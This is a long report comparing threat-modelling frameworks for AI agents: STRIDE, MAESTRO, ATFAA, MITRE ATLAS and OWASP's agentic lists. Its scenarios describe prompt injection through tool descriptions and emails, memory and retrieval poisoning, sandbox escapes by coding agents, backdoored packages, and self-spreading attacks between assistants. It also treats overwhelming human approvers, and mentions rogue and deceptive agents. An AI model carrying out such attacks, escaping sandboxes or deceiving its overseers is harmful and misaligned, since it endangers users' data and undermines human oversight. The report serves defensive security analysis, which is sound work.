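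All this takes time, and some systems don't need it. *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, a MAESTRO playbook, says the method is likely overkill for a single call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy. For anything more complex, it recommends using MAESTRO alongside OWASP's list of threats. Bishop Fox similarly expects teams to use MAESTRO and STRIDE together.

### Starting from assets

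Three Intel employees, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, divide the system by what an attacker might want to read or change. They identify eight types of AI asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- criteria for validating or monitoring the model
- the results of that validation or monitoring
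- hyperparameters, which are settings for the model's design, its data and its training

They then list nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset. Four concern reading it: the attacker can read all of it, read part of it, infer its contents, or only observe when the system uses it. Four concern changing it: the attacker can change it without limits, change it within limits, change it indirectly through something else, or add to it without being able to read it. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

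"Contribute", the ability to add to an asset without reading it, is especially useful for analysing agents. An attacker who controls the description of a tool that an agent loads over MCP can write anything in that part of the model's input, but can't read the user's question. Similarly, the sender of EchoLeak's email could add text to Copilot's prompt but couldn't open the internal documents beside it. "Contribute" describes the sender's position more precisely than spoofing or tampering.

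In the method's first phase, the team works out what capabilities an attacker could gain over each asset through weaknesses in its own system or in third-party components. Where the team can't inspect a component, such as a model trained by another company, it records its assumptions and the reasons for them. In the second phase, the team compares these capabilities with a library of known attacks, which lists the capabilities each attack needs.

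For example, an attacker who wants to get offensive advertisements past an image filter might use a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the filter accept any image containing it. They need both to contribute to the filter's training data and to make limited changes later to the images they submit. In general, let R be the set of pairs (asset, capability) that an attack requires, and F the set of pairs that an attacker could obtain. The attack is possible if, for every pair (a, c) in R, there is a pair (a, c′) in F such that having c′ implies having c.

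With this rule, the team can combine weaknesses from different parts of a system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to a coding assistant that writes Rust. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of a company's internal packages. They then get the assistant to add the internal package to a project without specifying the company's private registry as its source. When the assistant builds the program, the build tool downloads the malicious package. Adding packages and building programs are both normal for the assistant, so a reviewer looking at either one alone might well approve it.

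The method has two limits. The library contains only attacks already described, so a team cannot find a wholly new kind of attack by matching against it. The published algorithm also checks each requirement separately, so it doesn't check that one attacker could hold all the capabilities at the right time, although Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to consider different attackers. The team still has to put the steps in order and decide whether the attack would work.

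Other methods also start from assets. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) describes a seven-step method with diagram symbols for AI assets. A tool uses these symbols to suggest threats. The case study is an LLM system for a law firm.

Microsoft, where STRIDE began, now gives similar advice. A 2026 post on its security blog has the heading "Start with assets, not attacks". The assets include the integrity of prompts, contextual data and agent actions, as well as users' safety and their trust in the system. Elsewhere, Microsoft recommends treating AI threat modelling as a continuing engineering habit, not a one-off checklist.

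For agents with tools, Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* recommends giving each tool only the access it needs and requiring confirmation of risky actions. For such agents, it refers readers to OWASP's list of agent threats rather than a revised version of STRIDE.

### Lists of threats and techniques

*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents), a list of nine threats in five domains, and SHIELD, six groups of defences against them. An analyst rates each threat's likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection, then looks up the matching defences.

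| Threat | Domain | STRIDE category | Main SHIELD defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1. Hijacked reasoning | Cognitive architecture | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| T2. Corrupted or drifting goals | Cognitive architecture | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| T3. Poisoned knowledge or memory | Temporal persistence | Tampering, information disclosure | Integrity verification |
| T4. Unauthorized actions | Operational execution | Elevation of privilege | Segmentation, escalation control |
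| T5. Exhausted computing resources | Operational execution | Denial of service | Segmentation |
| T6. False identity or exploited trust | Trust boundary | Spoofing | Escalation control, segmentation, integrity verification |
| T7. Manipulated human trust | Trust boundary | Spoofing | Decentralized oversight |
| T8. Overwhelmed human or automated oversight | Governance circumvention | Denial of service | Decentralized oversight |
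| T9. Evaded governance | Governance circumvention | Repudiation | Immutable logs, heuristic monitoring |

Narajala and Narayan argue that existing frameworks fall short for agents, yet they place every one of their nine threats in a STRIDE category. Some placements are loose. For example, flooding human reviewers with trivial alerts so that they miss the real attack is denial of service only if the service is the reviewers' attention. Even so, their table is evidence that the categories can accommodate most attacks on agents. Narajala and Narayan add detail to those categories. An engineer thinking about denial of service would probably consider servers before human reviewers.

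SHIELD's defences are mostly familiar. Segmentation isolates components from each other, and escalation control grants permissions only when a task needs them. Heuristic monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, and integrity verification uses cryptography to detect unauthorized changes. Immutable logs are records that nobody can alter, and decentralized oversight divides approval among several independent people or systems.

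One pairing, of memory poisoning with cryptographic checks, looks weak. In an example from Narajala and Narayan, an agent wrongly classifies an unauthorized login as acceptable, records that conclusion, and later treats the record as evidence. A cryptographic check can show that nobody has changed the record since the agent wrote it, but not that the record was true.

ATFAA comes from a review of existing work, theoretical analysis and a panel of seven researchers and practitioners. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that they did not test it extensively by attacking live systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) judges the framework strongest on infrastructure and trust boundaries. Its weak points include the model's internal behaviour, browser security and interface design. These weaknesses matter for EchoLeak, in which the secret leaked when a chat window loaded an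 image.

MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, is a much larger catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It groups techniques by their role in an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft and other harm. An analyst takes an attack and asks, for each step, whether anything in the product would let someone carry it out. This produces a sequence of named techniques that other teams can recognize and compare with their own incidents.

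In 2025 Narajala and Narayan criticized ATLAS for concentrating on older machine learning attacks, but MITRE has since added much more material on agents. Zenity, a security company, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, including poisoning an agent's context. MITRE (2026) reported in May that its Secure AI project had helped update and expand ATLAS for agents and LLMs with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

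People can also use ATLAS to study whole attack chains. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports on incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew each attack as a flow, and looked for techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. Blocking one of these could stop several attacks. The team had incidents to work from, but someone designing a new agent has to imagine the attack flow first.

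### One poisoned tool in four frameworks

To compare the frameworks, suppose that the online shop's agent uses a parcel-tracking tool from an outside company. Someone who controls the tool's server adds an instruction to the tool's description to look up the customer's past orders before tracking a parcel and include them in the request. The agent's software copies the description into the prompt.

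When a customer asks about a parcel, the model looks up the orders and sends them to the tracking tool. The agent has permission for both steps, and the customer gets a correct answer. The table classifies the attack under each framework's definitions.

| Framework | Where the analyst would look | Likely labels | What the framework adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | The flow from the tracking server, the agent's process and the flow back | Tampering, elevation of privilege, information disclosure | The properties at risk, including the confidentiality of customers' orders |
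| ASTRIDE | The same diagram | The same three, plus prompt injection and unsafe tool use | A reminder that a tool's description can act as an instruction |
| MAESTRO | Mainly the agent ecosystem and its links with data operations | Tool misuse, goal manipulation, supply chain attack, data leakage | Attention to the tool's supplier and to effects in other layers |
| ATFAA | Cognitive architecture and operational execution | Hijacked reasoning (T1), unauthorized actions (T4) | Two linked threats, with monitoring, segmentation and escalation control as defences |

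STRIDE already covers the harm, although "tampering" may not fit if the supplier wrote the malicious sentence. A supplier is entitled to edit its own description, so an integrity check would find nothing wrong. MAESTRO is more useful here because it requires the analyst to consider whether the supplier might be malicious. ASTRIDE describes how the attack works most directly.

ATFAA best describes the last two steps. Its definition of unauthorized actions includes sequences of harmless operations that together produce an unauthorized result. An analyst using that definition might ask whether the order lookup and the tracking request are safe together, but they would still have to pick out that combination from all the others the agent could make.

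ATLAS seems to have a more specific entry. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial reference page with the same name as the catalogue, lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" as a technique added in February 2026. By its own account, the page's version numbers and exact counts come mainly from a commercial vendor, not from MITRE. A specific name helps a team record the attack or search for it, but to judge whether it would work against the shop, the team also needs to know what the agent can read and where it can send the results.

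### Do more categories help analysts find chains?

Extra categories help when a reviewer would otherwise never think of a threat, such as an attack that overloads the people who approve an agent's actions.

But more categories do little to help analysts trace an attack across components. ASTRIDE's extra category would raise the number of checks on Schneider's email assistant from 24 to 28, and Novack's two would raise it to 32 instead. Each added check still concerns only one component. A reviewer using ASTRIDE might realize that the email could carry instructions, yet fail to connect it with the preview service that leaked the secret.

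Leath and Huang's scan suggests the same conclusion. Their tool already had the labels from both MAESTRO and a variant of STRIDE, but the danger came from how the gaps it found were connected.

The asset-centred method goes further because the team combines capabilities from different parts of the system, and ATLAS can help a team recognize a sequence that attackers have used before. Both depend on attacks that somebody has already worked out. To find a new one, a team has to choose an entry point and trace what an attacker could do next, for instance through five zones: input, planning, tool execution, memory and communication between agents. It can then use any categories to question each step.

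## Which threats arise from what an agent reads, remembers and does?

After choosing a path through an agent, an analyst still needs to consider what could go wrong at each step. OWASP's guide *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* lists 17 threats (T1 to T17), grouped by what the agent can do, such as store memories or call tools. The current version, 1.1, dates from December 2025. In August 2026, the page of the group behind the guide, OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative*, listed newer companion documents but no newer edition.

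OWASP thinks STRIDE and PASTA are based on traditional vulnerabilities, and that teams must expand them or map them to AI. It calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but its guide follows no method, partly because methods can discourage newcomers. The guide also omits threats that OWASP covers in other lists, including ordinary web flaws and the general weaknesses of LLMs. A team that checked only the guide's 17 threats could miss the ordinary web flaw that EchoLeak also relied on.

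The guide gives no figures for how often any of these attacks succeeds. Most of its scenarios are hypothetical, although a few retell real incidents. They help a team decide what to look for, but not which threats are most likely.

### Six questions about the agent

OWASP arranges the threats along a "decision path" of six questions. Each "yes" adds a group of threats to consider.

1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take? If so, consider goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviour (T7) and untraceable actions (T8).
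2. Does it rely on stored memory? Consider memory poisoning (T1) and cascading hallucination (T5).
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? Consider tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), unexpected code execution (T11), abuse of the protocols that connect agents (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17).
4. Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? Consider identity spoofing (T9).
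5. Does it need people in order to work well? Consider overwhelmed human reviewers (T10) and manipulation of users (T15).
6. Does it depend on several interacting agents? Consider poisoned communication (T12), rogue agents (T13) and human attacks on groups of agents (T14).

The online shop's agent chooses its own steps, remembers customers, calls tools and deals with people. It presumably also relies on customers' logins. Only the last question gets a "no", which removes three threats and leaves 14, so the path doesn't narrow the search much for an agent like this.

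The questions are more useful for suggesting threats than for ruling them out, because a "no" can also be misleading. David C's CV-scoring tool could follow fixed steps. Answering "no" to the first question would then rule out goal manipulation, but one hidden line in a CV could still change a candidate's score. OWASP covers that attack as prompt injection in its separate list for LLM applications. Missing logs are also a problem whether or not the software chooses its own steps.

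### The Agentic Top 10

OWASP released version 1.1 together with a shorter list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced this list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as a common language for the field. Its ten entries are agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10).

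Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the ten, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack. But OWASP's two lists sometimes classify the same case differently. In July 2025 an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into Amazon's Q coding agent. The Top 10's announcement lists this as tool misuse and the longer guide puts it under supply chain, and either label is reasonable. The guide also puts a Replit coding agent's deletion of a database under supply chain, although no supplier had been compromised, whereas the announcement lists it as a rogue agent. Hernan and colleagues' advice not to worry much about labels still seems sound.

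The threat numbers can cause more trouble than the labels. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook for that framework, starts from an older OWASP list of 15 threats and adds its own, numbered T16 to T47. A team that cites "T17" in a report should name the list it comes from.

### The 17 threats and STRIDE

OWASP doesn't match its threats to STRIDE, so the STRIDE matches in the table below are approximate and based on Shostack's definitions of the six categories. The Top 10 entries are also the closest matches by name and description.

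| Threat | Top 10 | Nearest STRIDE category | What that category leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1. Memory poisoning | ASI06 | Tampering | The agent may write the false entry itself, and the harm may come weeks later |
| T2. Tool misuse | ASI02 | Elevation of privilege | Every call may be within the agent's permissions |
| T3. Privilege compromise | ASI03 | Elevation of privilege | Little, except that agents can inherit permissions in the middle of a task |
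| T4. Resource overload | None | Denial of service | The agent can multiply the load, and the harm may be a bill, not an outage |
| T5. Cascading hallucination | ASI08 | Tampering, loosely | The first false statement may come from the model |
| T6. Goal manipulation | ASI01 | Tampering or elevation of privilege | Text that the agent was meant to read can change its aim |
| T7. Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | ASI10 | None | There may be no attacker |
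| T8. Untraceable actions | None | Repudiation | A log of actions may not explain why the model chose them |
| T9. Identity spoofing | ASI03 | Spoofing | An agent can act for an attacker under a user's genuine identity |
| T10. Overwhelmed human reviewers | ASI09 | Denial of service, loosely | Reviewers may keep answering but approve carelessly |
| T11. Unexpected code execution | ASI05 | Elevation of privilege | Running code may be part of the agent's job |
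| T12. Poisoned agent communication | ASI07 | Tampering or spoofing | A genuine agent can pass on a false message |
| T13. Rogue agents | ASI10 | Spoofing or elevation of privilege | A rogue agent may hold valid credentials |
| T14. Human attacks on groups of agents | ASI03 | Elevation of privilege | Each agent may assume that another has already checked a request |
| T15. Manipulation of users | ASI09 | Spoofing, loosely | The user is right about which agent is speaking but wrong to trust it |
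| T16. Protocol abuse | ASI07 | Tampering or spoofing | A misleading message may satisfy the protocol's rules |
| T17. Supply chain compromise | ASI04 | Tampering | The supplier may be the attacker |

Most of these threats predate AI agents. Ordinary software also faces excessive permissions (T3), overload (T4), missing logs (T8), impersonation (T9), running an attacker's code (T11) and compromised suppliers (T17). Tool misuse (T2) is largely the confused deputy problem, and T14 extends that problem to several agents. Attacks on messages and protocols (T12 and T16), tired reviewers (T10) and confidence tricks (T15) are also familiar. Rogue agents (T13) resemble malicious insiders.

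Memory poisoning (T1) resembles older attacks such as poisoned training data and the malicious comments that web developers guard against, but it changes the information a running agent relies on. OWASP calls goal manipulation (T6) and misaligned behaviour (T7) inherently agentic. It treats cascading hallucination (T5) as an agent's version of language models' known tendency to state plausible falsehoods.

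### Text that changes the plan

An agent that plans in text adds its plan to the prompt, next to everything it has read, so text from an outside source can change the plan as well as the next answer. OWASP treats goal manipulation (T6) as an extension of prompt injection, because an injected goal can keep influencing the agent's decisions long after the step that introduced it.

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent processes employees' expense claims. An attacker hides instructions in a submitted document, and the agent starts to put speed ahead of security and approves large payments without verifying them. Nobody has stolen data or broken into the payment system, and the agent is still processing claims, so someone who checked only whether it was doing its job might notice nothing wrong.

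The change can also be gradual. In another scenario the attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time. Each new plan seems to follow from the previous one, but the agent ends up far from what its owner wanted. A reviewer who compared each plan only with the previous one would probably miss the change, and would need to compare each plan with the original request.

OWASP includes a third kind of attack under T6, which targets agents that review their own work before acting. The attacker triggers endless self-analysis that keeps the agent from making decisions in time. The agent's aim hasn't changed, so this looks more like denial of service.

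OWASP links prompt injection to six of the Top 10's entries, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article about OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security. A team shouldn't treat those six as independent risks, because one injected email could lead to several of them in turn.

### False memories

Memory poisoning (T1) usually takes several steps. An attacker gets a false statement into a conversation or document. The agent saves it, perhaps as part of a summary. In a later session, the software retrieves the saved text and adds it to the prompt, where the model treats it as established fact.

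In OWASP's simplest scenario, an attacker repeatedly tells an AI travel agent that chartered flights are free. The agent stores this false rule in its memory and then books flights without payment. The attack works only if the booking system relies on what the agent remembers. If separate code looked up the price and took the payment, the false rule would confuse the conversation but wouldn't get the attacker a free flight.

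Shared memory makes the attack more serious. If an attacker corrupts the refund policy that several agents consult in a customer service system, agents that never dealt with the attacker start giving wrong refunds. Schneider similarly describes a summary written for one user on Tuesday becoming context for another user on Friday. An analyst therefore has to know who can write to the memory and who will later read from it, as these may be different groups.

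OWASP also lists attacks that exploit what an agent forgets. An attacker can spread an attempt to gain administrator rights over several sessions, each of which looks harmless on its own. The agent's short-term memory holds only part of the history, so the model never has enough of it at once to detect the attempt. A longer memory might help, but it would also give an attacker more places to leave false information.

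*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which an attacker plants text in the model's long-term memory. Weeks later, Gemini may still give wrong answers and follow the attacker's instructions. The paper also observes that companies increasingly use memory to adapt agents without retraining them. Retraining is normally controlled, with chosen data and tests before release. An agent that learns through its memory changes while in use, and outsiders may supply some of what it learns.

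### How can five documents matter among millions?

Documents that an agent retrieves through RAG can mislead it much as false memories can. OWASP's guide leaves most of this problem to its list for LLM applications, but the Top 10 includes it under memory and context poisoning.

Schneider cites PoisonedRAG, an experiment presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, in which an attack with five poisoned documents among millions succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experiment used plain dense retrieval, which turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers representing their meaning and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

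So few documents can be enough because only the passages closest to the question reach the model. A planted document has to rank above only the others on the same subject, even if the collection holds millions on other subjects. If the software retrieves the five closest passages, five well-written fakes could displace all the genuine ones, but they would affect only the answers to questions they closely resemble.

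The success rate measures the attack's effect on answers rather than actions. In the scenario where Schneider cites it, the attack succeeds when the attacker's content reaches a user, for example as a link to a fake login page. For the same passage to make an agent move money, the agent would also have to choose the right tool and get past any checks on it. Schneider adds that the attack is weaker but still works when companies combine several search methods and rerank the results. The figure is therefore good evidence that simple retrievers are vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how likely a team's own agent is to fail.

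### When an agent believes its own mistakes

In cascading hallucination (T5), an agent makes a false statement that it or another agent later treats as evidence. Suppose a model invents a product feature while answering a customer, and the software saves the answer. When another customer asks about the feature, the agent finds the earlier answer in its records and repeats it with more confidence. Asking the agent to check its work may not help, because the records it checks against contain the same mistake.

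In an OWASP example with several agents, one wrongly judges an unusual payment to be legitimate, and the others accept that judgement and act on it. Narajala and Narayan's login example shows that the same thing can happen with a single agent.

Neither example needs an attacker, but OWASP's four detailed scenarios for T5 all have one. In one, someone plants a false treatment guideline in a medical system, whose recommendations then get steadily worse. This is hard to distinguish from memory poisoning (T1). The distinction is clearer if T1 covers false statements that an attacker plants and T5 covers how any false statement spreads, whatever its source.

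One of the four scenarios leads to a more familiar kind of breach. The attacker tricks the agent into trying to call service addresses that don't exist. OWASP says this can leak data by accident. Anyone who controlled one of those addresses could presumably collect whatever the agent sent there.

### Permitted tools

OWASP defines tool misuse (T2) as an attack that stays within the agent's permissions. In one of its scenarios, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract valuable customers' records and send them through an automated email system. As with Shadowleak, the agent would pass a permission check at either step.

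An attacker may need to change only a detail of what an agent does. In another scenario, a booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one. This is tool misuse without goal manipulation, because the agent is still trying to book a seat and calls the right tool. Many attacks involve both. OWASP also describes an office assistant that reads a malicious message, searches the user's data for sensitive information and puts it in a calendar invitation to the attacker. The message changes the assistant's goal, and the assistant then misuses the calendar to send out data.

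Tools that accept ordinary language give an attacker more opportunity to misuse them. Sotiropoulos imagines a tool that can carry out a request to clean up old items and summarize the result. An attacker's message persuades the agent that current records are old. The agent deletes them, then sends the summary and the affected data outside the company. The tool's designer left the model to decide what "old" means. A tool that required a date, and refused to delete anything newer, would leave much less to interpretation.

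### Borrowed permissions

In privilege compromise (T3), an agent gets access it should not have. OWASP describes an attacker who gets an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then uses a configuration error to keep them. In another scenario, an attacker moves from a company's HR system into its finance system because nobody has restricted the agent to one system.

If stricter permissions would have stopped the attack and still let the agent do its job, the problem was probably excessive privilege rather than tool misuse. If the agent needed both permissions, the team has to control how the agent uses them together, which is harder.

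Agents often work under service accounts or API keys instead of a person's login. OWASP warns that these accounts may lack the oversight that applies to a person's session. An agent can also pass its permissions to another agent. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. When the assistant hands a task to a less privileged agent, it passes the token along too. An attacker can then ask the second agent to make a private repository public. A diagram of each agent's intended permissions would not show this threat, because nobody intended the second agent to have the token.

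A similar gap can arise when permissions change between the moment an agent checks them and the moment it acts, a threat MAESTRO lists. This is an old software problem, but an agent may wait hours for an answer or an approval, which gives permissions more time to change.

### Code that the agent writes or runs

Many agents write and run code, which exposes them to unexpected code execution (T11). An attacker may be able to run their own code by influencing what the agent writes or downloads, without having to find a programming error to exploit. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets an agent that manages servers to generate setup scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and turn off logging.

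Sotiropoulos describes a demonstrated attack on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. A routine task leads the agent to an attacker-controlled web page containing instructions to download and run a script. Auto-GPT runs the script inside a container, which should isolate it from the rest of the computer, but the script exploits a configuration error to escape and gain access to the whole machine.

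Recent flaws in two coding agents show how a safeguard can fail when it depends on something that the agent or an attacker can change. Help Net Security reports a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool that runs commands on an approved list without asking the user. By altering the environment in which those commands run, an attacker could make a harmless one, such as a request to list versions of a project, carry out something else. The approved list then worked in the attacker's favour, because Cursor ran the command automatically. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a flaw let the agent's own output change the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it.

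Coding agents account for much of the evidence in OWASP's 2026 report, making up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. Of these projects, n8n, a workflow automation tool, has the most published security advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22). The advisory counts cover known flaws, not attacks. A project can have many advisories because it is insecure, because many people examine it, or because its developers report problems openly.

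### Load that the agent creates

Resource overload (T4) is denial of service, but an agent can make the attack worse. An ordinary web server does roughly the same work for each request, while an agent may respond to one request with a long series of model calls. OWASP notes that some agents can also start new tasks and bring in other agents.

If each task starts three more, the first task leads to a total of 364 after five rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). Limiting how many requests a stranger can send would do little here, because the stranger sent only one.

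An attacker may try to distract an agent rather than disable it. OWASP gives the example of an agent that monitors home security cameras. The attacker uses another, insecure device in the house to send the agent a stream of false motion alerts. The agent prioritizes these alerts, which delays its examination of the real intruder. Because the system stays online, a test that checked only whether it was running would not detect the problem.

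An attacker can also target a company's money by using up its quota of calls to an outside service, which blocks legitimate users and leaves the company with the bill. MAESTRO's playbook lists attacks on an agent's budget separately, because the agent may keep working throughout. STRIDE's definition of denial of service doesn't obviously cover a service that works normally but costs far more than it should.

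### What a supplier can change

OWASP includes supply chain attacks as T17 in version 1.1, although the introduction still says they are not a new threat because OWASP's list for LLM applications already covers them. Agents have more for a supplier to corrupt because they depend on prompts, models and tool descriptions as well as code, and a change to any of these can alter what an agent does.

In the Amazon Q case, the attacker added their prompt to the product's public code repository. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's system to a "near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in version 1.84.0. It did not work as intended, but OWASP still counts the case as a warning because the malicious instruction reached users through a normal update from a company they trusted.

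A larger incident followed in March 2026, according to Help Net Security. It involved LiteLLM, a software package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. Attack software called hackerbot-claw obtained the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM through a security company's compromised build system, then published two versions with a backdoor. They were available for three hours, during which people and automated systems downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, because one company's systems may download the same package repeatedly and a download doesn't prove that the backdoor ran.

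Anyone who maintains ordinary software would recognise these attacks on code. An agent adds to the risk because of the access it already has when the bad code arrives. An agent framework may hold keys to a model, a database and an email account, so one compromised package can expose all of them.

Checking a supplier once is not enough either. The developers of postmark-mcp, a package that let agents use an email service, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that copied data out. A supplier can also make a harmful change without touching the code a team has reviewed. MAESTRO describes an MCP server that changes its tool descriptions after the team has approved them, which is known as a rug pull. The model may then follow instructions that nobody at the company has read. Schneider recommends recording the exact description when the team approves it, so that they can notice later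 changes.

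## Which threats involve several agents, human approvers or no attacker at all?

The nine other threats on OWASP's list depend on other agents, people or the agent's own judgement. Poisoned messages (T12), rogue agents (T13), abuse of delegation (T14), protocol abuse (T16) and false identities (T9) arise mainly where agents work together. Overwhelmed reviewers (T10), misled users (T15) and untraceable actions (T8) concern the people who are supposed to supervise an agent. Misaligned behaviour (T7) may occur without an attacker.

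### Messages, protocols and identities

In agent communication poisoning (T12), an attacker plants false information in the messages that agents send each other. In one OWASP scenario, the attacker forges messages to make it appear that the other agents have already agreed on something. In another, the attacker introduces small disagreements until the agents can no longer solve problems together.

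Protocol abuse (T16) exploits the rules by which agents find and instruct each other. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) describes these rules for an early version of Agent2Agent. Each agent has an Agent Card, a public file that lists its skills, its web address and the authentication it requires. Another agent reads the card and sends a task to that address. An attacker can publish a card with a trusted company's name and logo, then collect the data that other agents send or give them malicious instructions. In an OWASP scenario, the attacker's agent exploits a missing check in the step where agents settle what the user has consented to, and a deletion goes ahead without the user's consent.

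Huang and Habler recommend that agents sign their messages cryptographically. A signature can prove which agent sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. But the signature is still valid when a genuine agent repeats what it read on a malicious web page, so signing does not protect against misled senders.

An attacker who steals an agent's identity (T9) may not need to mislead a model. OWASP describes an attacker who finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to call the company's services directly. A classifier that looks for injected instructions has no effect on those calls. STRIDE handles this case well as spoofing, but it helps less when an injected instruction leads the real agent to send malicious emails from the user's real account, which OWASP also counts as impersonation.

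### From an exposed agent to a privileged one

Usually only a few agents in a group deal with outsiders. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that the other agents may have more authority, and that an attacker can influence them only through what the exposed agents pass on.

Suppose a software company uses three agents. One reads bug reports from the public, one writes fixes and one releases new versions. A stranger submits a report claiming that the project's maintainers want a particular package added. The first agent can only read reports and write summaries, so its designers may have considered it harmless. It writes in its summary that the maintainers have requested the package. The second agent receives this summary from an agent with valid credentials and adds the package. The third agent receives the change from the agent responsible for writing fixes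 and publishes it.

Suppose one agent summarises bug reports from the public and the summaries pass through other agents. Each receiving agent can confirm which agent sent the message, but if the summary omits that a claim came from the public, the claim looks like another agent's own statement. An analyst therefore has to record where each piece of text originated as well as which agent delivered it. The summaries deserve no more trust than the bug reports behind them.

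Delegation (T14) can weaken checks in a similar way. OWASP describes an attacker who repeatedly passes a request between interdependent agents until the system grants extra access on the assumption that an agent has already validated it. A rogue agent (T13), which an attacker has introduced or compromised, can exploit the same assumption from inside the system. In one example, it sends a fraudulent payment through several low-privilege agents, whose partial approvals let the payment avoid a manual check.

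### How far can one malicious file spread?

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread between assistants that never communicate directly. Each simulated person had an assistant with its own files and memory, and asked it to read, write and edit documents that other people's assistants would later read. The attacker initially controlled one document, which contained instructions for the assistant to remember a goal and send every new document through the attacker's web service before saving it. The service added a copy of the attack to each document. The next assistant to read one of these documents could store the same instructions and continue the cycle.

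The researchers simulated 36 workflows with 3 to 12 assistants each, and ran each workflow twice with each of four models. In the table, the first hop is the original document infecting an assistant, and each later hop is a document from an infected assistant infecting another assistant.

| Model | Average share of assistants that stored the goal | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
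|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, the researchers estimated p, the probability that a chain continues for one more hop. If S(1) is the share of runs in which the original document infects at least one assistant, the share that reaches hop h is S(1) × p^(h−1). For GPT-5.6 Luna, p was 0.71, so about half of the surviving chains died out every two hops (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, p was 0.98, so only about 2% of the surviving chains died out at each hop.

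In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three malicious documents, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% when they ran on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Just over half of the infected assistants did not infect any others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. A team with limited time should probably start with the documents that most assistants read.

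These numbers come from a poorly defended system. The assistants ran in OpenClaw, which by default doesn't screen what an assistant stores in memory and lets it contact any public website. Blocking unknown websites would have cut off the attacker's service, and without that service the attack degraded with every hop. The attack was also expensive to develop. The researchers needed 4,002 development jobs to find a version that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost.

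Experiments with direct messages had less alarming results. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them an idea to spread. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and a message about AI supremacy had no effect on three of the six models tested. When the first agent could contact only one other, the idea usually spread no further. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune, but the warning might work less well against an attacker who knows about it.

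Repeating a failed attack can also make it succeed. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an attempt to extract sensitive information from a group of agents failed in all five trials, but when the researchers repeated the same prompt up to 15 times, it worked in three out of five. The sample is tiny, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that a system can resist an attack.

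### Approval fatigue

Teams often require a person to approve risky actions. An attacker can defeat this safeguard by overwhelming that person (T10). In OWASP's scenario, the attacker gives reviewers too many tasks, false deadlines and complicated decisions until they approve requests in a hurry.

Reviewers can also become careless when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

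Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

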